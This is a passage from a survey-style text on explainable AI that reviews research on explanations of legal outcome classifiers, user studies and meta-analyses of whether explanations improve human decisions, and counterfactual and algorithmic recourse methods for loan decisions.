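Namazov and colleagues call the faithfulness scores strong, which is fair for MaRC in the first two rows. But MaRC has an advantage on this test because it chooses its passages by optimising nearly the same quantities. ISR's sufficiency was hardly better than random words'. The methods also extract different amounts of text, which can affect the scores. When they removed the same share of words for every method and retrained the classifier, ISR did better than MaRC, and a simple ranking by the network's attention weights did better than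 both.

The lawyers' part of the study used ten cases in which the court had found a violation, five about the right to a fair trial and five about private and family life. Expert A read the facts and marked the passages that supported the outcome. Expert B then read only the passages extracted by Expert A and by each method, and decided whether they supported a violation and whether they were enough to conclude that one had occurred. ISR's passages failed on both counts in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's in seven.

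Many of MaRC's passages were meaningless fragments, such as "stated that, based" or "000 . 8 . on 28". Expert B commented on one case that the words made no sense at all. Expert A had chosen whole paragraphs or long stretches of text that told the story in order. MaRC's passages came to 5,183 tokens (words and punctuation marks) in total and Expert A's to 3,959, so length alone doesn't explain the difference.

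The study used only ten cases and one judge, so it can't show that lawyers prefer MaRC to ISR. Even if the cases were a random sample, nine failures out of ten would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 55 to nearly 100 percent, and seven with a rate from 35 to 93 percent. There is better evidence that most of ISR's output is useless to lawyers. In an earlier round, several experts rated individual passages from five other cases and found that 8 of ISR's 170 passages supported the outcome, as did 13 of MaRC's 159.

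The expert work cost thousands of euros, so Namazov and colleagues tested whether language models could replace Expert B. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Llama 3.1 did best on sufficiency, with 0.40, but the confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 0.71. Gemma 2 got −0.03 without examples. When the models also saw polished versions of Expert B's comments on similar cases, Gemma and Mixtral agreed with each other at 0.87, but with Expert B only at about 0.2. Agreement between the two models was therefore a poor indicator of quality. All three models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

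### Accurate classifiers that learned the wrong law

Lawyers may reject a correct explanation because the model is flawed, and even a very accurate model can be flawed. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, showed this with artificial cases whose rules they knew. In one experiment, people qualify for a benefit for visiting their spouse in hospital only if they meet six conditions. One concerns pensionable age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men. Another requires the visitor to live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the spouse is an in-patient, and at least 50 miles away if the spouse is an out-patient.

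Neural networks trained on 2,400 such cases decided about 99 percent of new ones correctly. Steging and colleagues then created test cases that met every condition except possibly one, so that the answer depended on that condition alone. The networks scored between 50 and 53 percent on the age condition and 50 percent on the distance condition, about what guessing would achieve.

The networks had still classified most cases correctly because people who didn't qualify usually failed several conditions at once. In the 1993 experiment that Steging and colleagues were repeating, four of the six conditions were enough to classify 98.95 percent of the cases. Training on cases where people were refused for failing exactly one condition helped a good deal. With 50,000 such cases, a network with one hidden layer reached 98.5 percent on the age condition and 97.2 percent on distance.

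The same thing happened with a real law. Under Dutch tort law, people must repair damage only if, among other things, the act can be imputed to them. Networks trained on 500 cases were right about 98 to 99 percent of the time. But in test cases where the act could not be imputed and the right output was 0, the average output was 0.875, so the networks had largely failed to learn this condition.

Highlighting the important inputs wouldn't necessarily reveal such errors. After improved training, the 1993 networks treated women as pensionable from about 45 and men from about 50, both about 15 years too early. An explanation that named age and gender would still have been correct, and a lawyer would have found it plausible, since the law refers to both.

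Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024), in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, looked for legal reasoning in a classifier trained on human rights cases. They ranked the paragraphs of each case with Integrated Gradients and with a contrastive method, which looks for what separates the predicted outcome from an alternative. Both rankings had little relation to which paragraphs the judges cited in their rulings, with correlations between 0.003 and 0.094 in absolute value, where 0 means no relationship.

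The comparison was rough, because software had identified the cited paragraphs by matching text, and a judge may cite a paragraph without giving it much weight. The classifier was also poor at recognising claims that the court had rejected. It identified only about 10 percent of them, so for those claims there may have been little sound reasoning for any method to find.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues also erased information about legal concepts from the model's internal representation of each case, and found no statistically significant loss of performance. They conclude that such models have no reliable grounding in legal reasoning. The erasure result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the largest drop in F1 was 0.26, which is big on a scale from 0 to 1, and a real effect can easily miss significance when there are few annotated cases.

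### What an expert's rejection shows

Namazov and colleagues conclude that the models' reasons for predicting violations differ substantially from those of legal experts. This conclusion is reasonable for MaRC, whose passages do account for much of the model's confidence, but too strong for ISR. If ISR's passages preserve barely more of the prediction than random words do, they may not be the model's reasons, and Expert B may just have rejected a bad explanation.

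Testing the model, rather than asking more lawyers, would settle whether the explanation or the model is at fault. In the Moscow case, someone could change the wait from nine years to six months and leave everything else the same. If nothing else made the trial unfair, the prediction should change. If it doesn't, the model is at fault, and an explanation full of irrelevant words may accurately reflect that. If the prediction changes but the explanation didn't mention the wait, the explanation left out something that mattered. Steging and colleagues recommend testing each condition that experts consider essential in this way, which doesn't require an explanation method.

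The model may also respond to something relevant in a way no lawyer would. Long proceedings produce many dates, so a classifier that responded to the number of dates in the text would often be right about delay. A correct explanation of it would consist of fragments like "on 28", which mean nothing to a lawyer. An unfamiliar cue like this might be a discovery in some fields, but in law it would be a poor reason even if it usually worked, because a nine-year case summarised in two sentences would lose, and a party could improve its chances by listing more dates. Before relying on a model that reasons differently from lawyers, a court would need to see that it still gives the right answer when the cue and the legal condition indicate different outcomes.

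Some of the rejections were also due to presentation. The classifier processed the fragments within the full text, but Expert B saw only the fragments, often cut off just before or after the decisive term. Showing complete sentences might have made some of the fragments acceptable without any change to the model.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite research by Xu and colleagues that found low agreement among legal experts themselves about the reasons for outcomes. A model that fails to match one lawyer's selection may still match another's, so a fair test would compare how much the model disagrees with experts with how much experts disagree with each other. A selection like "stated that, based" can be rejected without this comparison.

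### Explanation and justification

Expert B had to decide whether the passages were enough to conclude that a violation had occurred. That calls for a justification, which gives reasons why the output is right, whereas an explanation of a classifier describes what led the model to its output. A legal justification needs a rule, the facts, and an argument that connects them. For the Moscow case it might read: "Everyone has the right to a hearing within a reasonable time. This case was simple and the applicant caused none of the delay, so nine years was too long." Highlighting "nine years" supplies one of the facts, but even a highlight that is faithful to the model can't supply the rule or the argument that nine years is too long.

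Researchers disagree about whether a legal AI system should explain the legal outcome or the algorithm's internal process. *Explainable NLLP*, a survey by Resck, Moreno-Vera and colleagues of 40 papers on explaining legal language software, reports that Robbins, as well as Atkinson and colleagues, would explain the outcome. A good argument for this is that a judge's written reasons aren't a record of the judge's thinking, and a court of appeal examines whether the reasons hold, not whether the judge had them in mind before deciding. By the same standard, a second program could search for a legal justification of the classifier's prediction, and the system could withhold the prediction if the program found none.

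In *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, Bench-Capon (2021) points out that explanation was central to older AI systems for law. These systems used arguments based on precedents and on factors, which are typical facts that favour one side. He considers using their techniques to explain the outputs of machine learning.

But a justification written afterwards can conceal the real cause. If the classifier relied on "Moscow", the second program could still write a faultless paragraph about the nine-year wait. An applicant elsewhere who had waited just as long might lose, and nobody who read the two decisions would learn why. Resck and colleagues are therefore right to want both kinds of account. A lawyer needs the justification to check one outcome, and an auditor needs a correct explanation to find bias across many cases. The comparison with judges is also limited, because anyone with access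 to the software can change the city and rerun the case.

Lawyers also seem dissatisfied with current methods outside the courtroom. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) used nine questionnaires and six interviews to ask legal experts about explanations of credit decisions. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and short of information, and judged them partly by whether they would help people use their rights under data protection law. *Exploring explainable AI in the tax domain* compared explanations of a tax fraud detector with the legal requirements for AI-supported decisions and also found the explanations inadequate.

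Some legal work needs no justification, however. *A Framework for Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review* (2019), whose authors use the method in their own commercial product, covers lawyers who search large collections for documents relevant to a dispute. A document is relevant if any passage in it is. If the software highlights that passage, the lawyer can read it and confirm the classification in seconds, and it hardly matters whether the classifier relied on the same words.

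## Whether people do better with an explanation

An explanation's usefulness is the measured difference it makes to what people understand, decide or do. Highlighting, for example, is useful in document review because it saves lawyers time. Researchers measure usefulness in several ways, and an explanation that does well on one measure can do badly on another.

### Four things that studies call usefulness

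- **Satisfaction:** people say that they like the explanation or find it helpful.
- **Understanding:** people can describe how the model works, or predict its output for a new case.
- **Appropriate reliance:** people follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.
- **Task performance:** people make better or faster decisions.

In *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, Stumpf, Teso and Daly advise researchers to measure both what people think they understand and what they actually understand, because people who overestimate their understanding may use a system too much. They also distinguish trust from reliance. Researchers can observe whether someone follows advice, but they can't measure trust directly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that few earlier reviews had examined measures of appropriate reliance in detail.

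Task performance is hard to interpret without a comparison. Suppose a loan officer working alone judges 70 percent of applications correctly, the AI alone judges 80 percent correctly, and the officer with the AI's prediction reaches 78 percent. The officer has gained eight percentage points, but the bank would have done better by using the AI alone. Researchers speak of complementary performance, or synergy, only when the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

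These numbers still don't measure what an explanation adds. To measure that, researchers have to compare officers who see both the prediction and an explanation with officers who see only the prediction. The table gives a hypothetical example with two such explanations and 100 applications, 80 of which the AI judges correctly.

| The officer sees | Follows right advice (of 80) | Overrules wrong advice (of 20) | Correct decisions |
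|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction alone | 72 | 6 | 78 |
| The prediction and a persuasive explanation | 78 | 1 | 79 |
| The prediction and an explanation that exposes errors | 76 | 12 | 88 |

The persuasive explanation improves accuracy by one point, but the officer now accepts 19 of the AI's 20 errors instead of 14. Researchers who measured only accuracy would count the explanation as a small success.

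Good reliance doesn't guarantee good performance either. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives a hypothetical example of two people who classify images with an AI that is right only 10 percent of the time. Both can always tell when it is right, and otherwise they use their own judgement. They rely on the AI equally well, but the person who is 80 percent accurate alone reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 percent, while the person who is 50 percent accurate alone reaches 55 percent.

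Fok and Weld also object to judging reliance by the outcome. If two loan applications are identical and only one borrower repays, the same advice is right for one and wrong for the other, and no officer could have known which in advance. They would call reliance appropriate when a person follows either their own judgment or the AI's, whichever is more likely to be right. This standard is fairer to the officer but harder to measure, because the researcher has to estimate how likely the person and the AI are to be right in each kind of case.

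### Explanations that say nothing

In the United States, people can start drawing a Social Security pension at any age from 62 to 70, and waiting raises the monthly payment. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used this choice to test whether satisfaction ratings differ between good explanations and empty ones. They recruited 189 people online and divided them into three groups of 63.

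Everyone practised on ten imaginary people or couples, choosing the age at which each person should file for the pension. After each answer, participants saw the best ages according to a calculator. One group saw nothing more. The second group also read a "placebic" explanation, which resembles an explanation but adds no information, for example that filing at 70 brings this person the most benefits in the long run. The third group also read what the study called an "actionable" explanation, which contains new information people can use in later decisions, for example that this person will live long and so should file later to get higher monthly payments. All three groups then took a test on ten new scenarios without help and could earn bonus pay for accuracy.

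| Average error in years | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Test | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

On the test, people who had read actionable explanations were about half a year closer to the best age than those who had read placebic ones (p = 0.0025). Their advantage over people with no explanation was smaller and could be due to chance (p = 0.073). They earned significantly more bonus pay than either other group. The bonus fell by a quarter for each year of error and reached zero at four years, so it didn't distinguish between larger errors. The abstract says that the actionable group significantly outperformed both others, but this is true only of bonus pay.

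The ratings didn't show the difference. On a seven-point scale, satisfaction with the AI agent was the same for placebic and actionable explanations, to within half a point. Satisfaction was also almost unrelated to test performance, with a correlation of −0.07 between satisfaction and error. People's ratings of how much the explanations had helped them were inconclusive. A company that surveyed its customers about the agent would therefore have had no reason to prefer the explanations that worked.

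Satisfaction with the practice section didn't differ significantly between the groups, though Shymanski and colleagues had expected people to like an empty explanation better than none. The idea of placebic information goes back to the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found in 1978 that people accept uninformative excuses for small inconveniences.

In an earlier experiment, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) taught online workers two chess tactics. The explanation "This move is the most advantageous" was placebic, because players already knew that the computer recommended the best move. The actionable explanation pointed out that the move attacks the king and a rook at once. Again, people did better on the test after actionable explanations than after placebic ones. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves in both experiments, so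 the results are better evidence about ratings than about methods such as SHAP.

Some researchers still rely heavily on ratings. For *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) added three explanation methods, including Kernel SHAP, to software for building models without programming, and tested them with 20 people. Novices rated the explanations useful, accurate and trustworthy, though they had no way of knowing whether the explanations were accurate. Experts were more critical. Abarca and colleagues conclude that the explanations improved people's confidence in the system, but every participant saw explanations, so the study can't show how confident people would have been without them.

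### What the meta-analyses found

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 articles. It compares explanations with two baselines. The effects are in standard deviations.

| People with a prediction and an explanation, compared with | Participants | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with no AI | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
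| People with the prediction alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If people's accuracy varied with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the first effect would be about five points and the second about one. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the prediction, so a vendor who reports only the first comparison can make almost any explanation look effective.

Even this small effect may be an overestimate. The effect was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero, in studies with a low risk of bias and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect was 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, example-based explanations 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

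The results apply to decisions that are either right or wrong. Haag excluded experiments in which people saw explanations only after completing a task, so the analysis leaves out studies about learning, like the one on Social Security. An explanation could therefore teach people something valuable without affecting these averages.

The newest figures come from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis of how people perform with generative AI. Its AI agents search for studies, extract the numbers and update the results. By October 26, 2026, it covered 1,955 effects from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure is based on only 171 effects, because few experiments had tested the AI alone.

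Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over unaided people in experiments where the AI gave an explanation than in experiments where it didn't. They present this finding as exploratory. It compares different experiments, which may also have differed in their tasks or in the quality of the AI, so it doesn't show that the same people would have done worse with the same AI's answer alone.

### Experiments with professionals

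Many of these experiments used online workers, who may know little about the task and have little reason to care about it. Professionals might make better use of an explanation, but the few experiments with them don't consistently show this.

*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a study with fraud analysts at Feedzai, a financial technology company. The analysts approved or declined past online purchases that the researchers already knew to be fraudulent or legitimate. In the baseline condition, they saw the transaction details and a model's score. In the other conditions, they also saw an explanation from LIME, SHAP or Tree Interpreter (a method for models built from decision trees). None of the three methods improved the analysts' decisions over the baseline.

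In a second study, participants did a task modelled on matching submitted scientific papers to suitable reviewers. They were not conference organisers, but an expert on peer review had helped to design the task. Participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods made significantly worse decisions than those who saw only the model's scores, although most of those who saw the highlights believed they were helpful. Satisfaction ratings failed more seriously here than in the Social Security study, because people approved of something that made their decisions worse.

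*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed experiments by other researchers, including one in which expert dermatologists were no more accurate with explained advice than with advice alone. Accuracy would have been three percentage points higher if a doctor and the AI had judged each case independently and a second doctor had decided when they disagreed. Of 16 conditions with explanations, across several tasks, this procedure was more accurate in 11 and less accurate in 3. It takes extra work whenever the doctor and the AI disagree, but it is an alternative worth considering for a clinic about to pay for explanation software.

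Some studies have found that explanations help. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports better performance with explanations. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes two experiments in which domain experts could either make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. Experts who first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic became better at judging their own ability, so they delegated more often and more effectively. They used the explanation to decide which cases to keep, whereas the fraud analysts had to use it to judge each transaction.

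### Why explanations add so little

One reason is that explanations make people more likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it is right. In the studies that Fok and Weld reviewed, simply showing an explanation could raise trust, in one case regardless of the explanation's quality. People who see an explanation before forming their own view may also anchor on it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations raised trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while links to sources had a more balanced effect.

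Agreeing with an AI more often improves a person's decisions if the AI is more accurate than the person, and worsens them if it is less accurate. The loan officer who saw the persuasive explanation followed 97.5 percent of the right advice and overruled 5 percent of the wrong advice. With an AI that is right 60 percent of the time, the same habits would give 58.5 + 2 = 60.5 correct decisions out of 100. An officer who saw only the prediction, and behaved as in the first row of the table, would get 54 + 12 = 66. The explanation would therefore reduce correct decisions by 5.5 per 100, although it added one with the better AI. Both results are below the 70 that the officer would get alone.

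Fok and Weld mainly argue that explanations lead to complementary performance only when they make the AI's answer easier to check. In one experiment they discuss, people had to decide whether a maze had a way out. Without an explanation, they had to solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI highlighted a path, they could follow it and see whether it crossed a wall. This check could only confirm that there was a way out, because a faulty path doesn't prove that there is none.

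The same kind of explanation can make one answer easy to check and leave another as uncertain as before, even when it is correct about the model in both cases. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the encyclopedia sentence that gives his birthplace, the reader can check the answer by reading that sentence. If an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise in its opening lines, the reader still has to read the rest, because the review may end by calling the film terrible.

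Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from published experiments. In five, people given explanations clearly outperformed both unaided people and the AI alone. Those were also the only five in which Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In three more, people working with the AI outperformed both, but they did so without explanations too. In the remaining 21, they did not outperform both. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public. A stronger test would classify new explanations before running the experiments.

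The theory also implies that no explanation can help with some decisions. A loan officer can't check whether an applicant will repay, because that depends partly on illnesses and job losses that haven't happened yet. But the officer can check whether the inputs are right. Seeing a contribution of −20 for years employed won't tell the officer whether the score is right, but it can prompt the officer to ask about a missing ten-year job. An experiment that used only accurate forms would miss this benefit.

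Other researchers blame post-hoc methods for describing the model badly, so that people have to judge both the advice and the explanation. This may be part of the problem, but Fok and Weld report that experiments found no significant difference in people's performance between interpretable models and post-hoc explanations. Making explanations more correct is therefore unlikely to be enough. Making them more convincing doesn't seem to help either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), fewer people beat the AI's accuracy with persuasive explanations than with its predictions alone.

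### Conditions under which explanations helped

Some explanations help because their designers started with the task instead of the model. For the reviewer-matching study, the researchers also built a tool that highlighted passages with similar content in the submitted paper and the reviewer's profile. People did better with these highlights than with the model's score alone or with standard explanations. The highlights showed people the evidence they needed for their own judgement, but not how the model had calculated its score.

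*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measures an explanation's value by how much it could improve a particular decision. In a reanalysis of an experiment on spotting deceptive texts, all three types of explanation improved people's accuracy compared with seeing the prediction alone. Fok and Weld count experiments on deceptive reviews as failures because people with explanations still didn't outperform both the unaided person and the AI. The two findings are compatible because whether an explanation counts as helping depends on the comparison.

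Feedback may also matter. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. In the typical study, participants judged about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice, and never learned whether their decisions were right. Only ten studies had conditions with such feedback.

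People who had explanations but no feedback did worse than the better of human and AI alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. People who had both seemed to do better, by 0.3, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. This is possibly because feedback lets people learn which explanations tend to accompany wrong answers. However, none of the studies varied the feedback itself, and only 24 effects came from conditions with both, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that test the effect of feedback directly.

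Many workplaces can't easily provide this feedback. A bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and it never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Training on old cases with known outcomes would partly substitute for this feedback, but those cases would include only people who got a loan.

### Useful explanations that are wrong

If an explanation is valuable because it helps people decide, it may not need to describe accurately how the model reached its answer. Fok and Weld accept this for single decisions. For example, if an AI solves a maze and shows a path that leads out, the path proves the answer right, however the AI found it.

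*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) argues that existing explanation methods aim at accurate representation, while decision-makers need guidance. It draws on the organisational theorist Karl Weick's theory of sensemaking, which holds that an account of events is valuable partly because it guides effective action, not only because it matches reality. In Li's system, one language-model agent writes explanations, a second uses them to make predictions, and a third revises the instructions when the explanations and predictions don't fit together. The system predicted customer departures, patient survival and clicks on live streams more accurately than leading alternatives.

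This is weaker support for putting usefulness ahead of accuracy than it may seem. Better predictions by a language model don't show that a manager who read the explanations would make better decisions. Li also attributes the gain to the explanations' fidelity, by which Li means how closely they match the true relationships in the data. So the explanations were useful because they were accurate about the world, though not necessarily about a particular model.

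Li's first theorem supplies a reply to anyone who would settle for a useful falsehood. Suppose a simplified explanation predicts about as well as the true model on today's cases, with average losses that differ by at most ε₀. Suppose also that in some group of cases it does worse by at least δ on average. If a share λ of new cases comes from that group and the rest resemble today's, then

extra loss from using the explanation ≥ λδ − ε₀

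The explanation can do better than the true model by at most ε₀ on cases that resemble today's, and it does worse by at least δ on the others, which make up a share λ of all cases. Weighting the two bounds by their shares, we find that the true model's overall advantage is at least λδ − (1 − λ)ε₀, which is at least λδ − ε₀.

The surrogate rule for the loan model wrongly refused people with an income of €45,000, three years of employment and no open loans. Suppose such people are 1 percent of applicants and the rule is right about everyone else. A broker who uses it to advise clients is then right 99 percent of the time. Now suppose the bank advertises to young people without debts, and 20 percent of applications are new ones from this group, while the other 80 percent have the same mix as before. Even though the rule and the bank's formula stay the same, the theorem guarantees that the rule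 will be wrong at least 0.2 × 1 − 0.01 = 19 percent of the time. The exact figure is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 20.8 percent.

The Social Security scenarios can mislead people in a similar way. Someone who learns that people with long lives should wait until 70 to claim will do well until they advise a couple with very different earnings. The lower earner may receive spousal benefits, which stop growing at 67, so waiting past 67 only costs them money.

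The theorem doesn't imply that such a change will happen, and a simplification is safe to use while its conditions hold. How much correctness matters therefore depends on what people do with the explanation. If they can check the answer and won't use the explanation again, an incorrect account of the model does little harm. The explanation needs to be true if people generalise from it to new cases, use it to audit the model for discrimination, or have nothing else to go on because they can't check the answer.

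### How to design a study

Participants at the Dagstuhl seminar planned an example experiment about intensive care. One bed is free, and a nurse has to choose which of ten patients gets it. An AI ranks the patients by urgency.

1. The researchers recruit nurses, because interpreting the explanations takes medical knowledge, and divide them into three groups.
2. Each nurse first chooses a patient without help.
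3. The nurse then sees the AI's ranking and makes a final choice. One group sees only the ranking, the second also sees a counterfactual, and the third also sees an attribution that compares two patients.
4. The AI is right in 80 percent of the cases, and the researchers report the results separately for right and wrong advice.
5. As an option, the nurses predict the AI's ranking for new patients, which tests their understanding. Questionnaires on trust and satisfaction come at the end.

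This plan provides every number needed to separate the four kinds of usefulness. The nurses' first choices show how well they do alone, and their final choices show how well they do with the AI, whose own accuracy is known. Comparing them with the ranking-only group isolates the effect of the explanation. Changes between the first and final choice show whether nurses switch to good advice, bad advice or both. Stumpf and colleagues also want researchers to test whether an explanation is correct before showing it to anyone.

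The plan, however, asks nurses for a first choice, which makes them think before they see the ranking and may protect them from anchoring on it. In a hospital where the ranking appears first, the same explanation might lead to more mistakes. Researchers could test this by adding a group that sees the ranking immediately. A group with placebic explanations would show whether the content matters or only the presence of some text. Feedback after each case would test whether people need to learn when to believe the AI.

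Explanations used for other purposes need different measures. When experts use them to correct a faulty model, the measure is whether the model improves more than it does when experts correct it without explanations. Stumpf and colleagues consider team performance and reliance irrelevant for an auditor. They would measure whether the auditor really understands the system and whether the explanations are correct and stable and cover enough cases.

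Small effects also require large studies. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 1,900 people in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting Haag's average effect of 0.09 at the usual 5 percent significance level. With 63 per group, as in the Social Security study, researchers can reliably detect only effects of about 0.5 or more. A small study that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is useless, and any large difference it finds may be due to chance.

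Few researchers can recruit thousands of nurses or fraud analysts. Chen and Talwalkar suggest screening explanations first with simulated users. They train a model on what a person would see, including the explanation, and test whether it can predict the right answer. At Feedzai, the simulations matched the disappointing results from the analysts. This method can identify explanations with little useful information before analysts spend time on them. Finding out whether people would notice and use the information in the remaining explanations still requires an experiment with people.

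## Whether an explanation shows what to change

An explanation is actionable if it shows its readers what they can do to reach a goal, so whether it is actionable depends on what they can change. Applicants who were refused a loan can change their own circumstances and hope for a different decision next time. Loan officers can correct an entry, ask for another document, offer a smaller loan or overrule the score. Developers can change the model, its inputs or its training data.

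### Reasons that aren't advice

The refused applicant earns €40,000, has two years of employment and is 20 points short. The attribution gave the open loan a zero, so an applicant who read it as a list of things to fix would not repay the loan. But repaying it adds 10 points, which is enough for approval when combined with €10,000 more income. Repaying the loan and staying in the job two more years would also be enough, since 40 + 20 − 0 = 60. Someone deciding what to change needs to know how each change would affect their own result, and the attribution doesn't show this because it compares them with other people.

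*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) separates two purposes that lenders' letters often mix. A principal reason works like a justification, naming what counted most against the applicant, while a counterfactual gives practical advice about what to change. The inputs that are hardest to change are the least useful as advice, but a justification may have to name them.

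### Searching for the smallest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, define counterfactual explanations with the proviso that "all other variables had remained constant". To find one, they keep the trained model f fixed and search for a new input x′:

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the desired output. The first term penalises missing it, and the second penalises moving far from the real case x. In practice the program solves for x′, increases λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. The distance is

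d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between people's values for input k and the middle value. Dividing by it puts euros and years on one scale. Adding up absolute differences favours answers that change only a few inputs, which are easier to communicate.

Suppose the median absolute deviation is €10,000 for income, three years for employment and one for the number of open loans. The last column shows what happens if incomes vary twice as much among the bank's customers.

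| Change that secures approval | Distance | Distance with more varied incomes |
|---|---|---|
| €20,000 more income | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Four more years of employment | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| No open loan and €10,000 more income | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The applicant is the same in both cases, but the nearest counterfactual is to wait four years in the first and to earn more in the second. Barocas and colleagues object that the spread of values in a bank's data doesn't measure how hard a change is for a given person. Wachter and colleagues present their distance measure only as a sensible first choice, and suggest giving people several counterfactuals.

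The search can also propose an impossible change. When Wachter and colleagues tested it on a model that predicted law students' grades, the counterfactuals for black students involved changing their race. This result is valuable to an auditor because it proves that the model's output depends on race, but it doesn't help a student who wants a better prediction.

### Changes that people can make

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, restrict the search to feasible actions. They look for the action a that solves

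min cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approved and a ∈ A(x)

A(x) is the set of actions open to a person with inputs x. It excludes impossible changes, such as lowering one's age, undoing a PhD, or going from 5 credit cards to 0.5. The cost function can reflect how hard each action is. In one version, moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income counts as harder than moving from the 50th to the 55th.

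For linear models, standard optimisation software either finds the easiest action that would change the decision or proves that none exists. In tests, this took less than a tenth of a second. The proof is important because a search that finds nothing may have missed an action that would work. But the existence of recourse can mean little. Under the loan formula, anyone could qualify with a high enough income, so a bank that claims to offer everyone recourse should also have to report how hard it would be for them to achieve.

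Ustun and colleagues applied the method to a dataset of 30,000 credit card customers. They trained several models with a penalty that removes inputs from the formula. A stronger penalty barely affected accuracy, but it left fewer people with any recourse. Among those who still had some, the median person had to move at least one input by 39 percentiles instead of 20. The others had none because one input recorded whether they had ever defaulted. Ustun and colleagues point out that a developer could replace it with one that records only recent defaults.

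### When one change causes another

The counterfactual "with an income of €60,000 you would have got the loan" assumes that everything else stays the same. If the applicant has to change jobs to earn that much, years employed fall to 0, the score is 60 + 0 − 10 = 50, and the bank refuses again. Barocas and colleagues describe this problem and its opposite, in which waiting for a raise also adds years of employment. After three more years, the applicant would need a raise of only €5,000, because 45 + 25 − 10 = 60. The new job would also be enough if the applicant repaid their existing loan. A letter that mentions only income omits both routes and the risk of changing jobs.

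Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, build such effects into the search. Instead of the smallest difference between two sets of inputs, they look for the cheapest intervention, and use a causal model to calculate what follows from it. In their example, a bank approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. An ordinary counterfactual would ask for $25,000 more salary or $5,000 more in the bank. But if people save 30 percent of their salary, a smaller raise is enough:

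1. The causal model accounts for 0.3 × 75,000 = $22,500 of the balance. The other $2,500 is particular to this applicant and stays the same.
2. The applicant's salary rises to $85,000.
3. The new balance is 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000.

The method also separates inputs that people can act on from inputs that can change but that people can't set directly. A credit score, for instance, may rise when someone earns or saves more.

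Karimi and colleagues compared advice for 50 people whom models had classified as credit risks. Following the older approach's advice would have taken on average 39 percent more effort with one type of model and 65 percent more with another. One 32-year-old man could have waited a year and asked for $800 less, but the older method would have told him to wait six years. These figures depend on how the researchers defined effort and on causal equations they estimated from the data.

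*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) warns that a wrong causal model can make advice ineffective, and that the true model is generally unknown. This seriously limits predictions about how much someone will save, but it is a weaker excuse for ignoring the job change, because the bank wrote the form and knows that a new job sets the years back to zero.

### How often the named reasons could change the decision

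In the United States, lenders commonly use SHAP or LIME to choose the reasons they give refused applicants. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measured how often changing one of those inputs could reverse the decision. Their responsiveness score for input j is the share of feasible changes to that input alone that would bring approval:

μⱼ(x) = Pr(f(x + a) = approved | a ∈ Aⱼ(x))

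In one of their examples, a person with three loans would be approved with two loans or none, but not with one, so the score for loans is 2/3. For the applicant in the loan example, the open loan scores 0 because repaying it adds only 50 points. The attribution was also 0, for a different reason, and a reader can't tell from either number that repaying the loan works together with a raise.

Cheon and colleagues trained models on three public lending datasets and listed the four highest-scoring inputs for each refused applicant. The table gives the results for logistic regression.

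| | HELOC | German | Give Me Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could get approval by changing one input | 41.0% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
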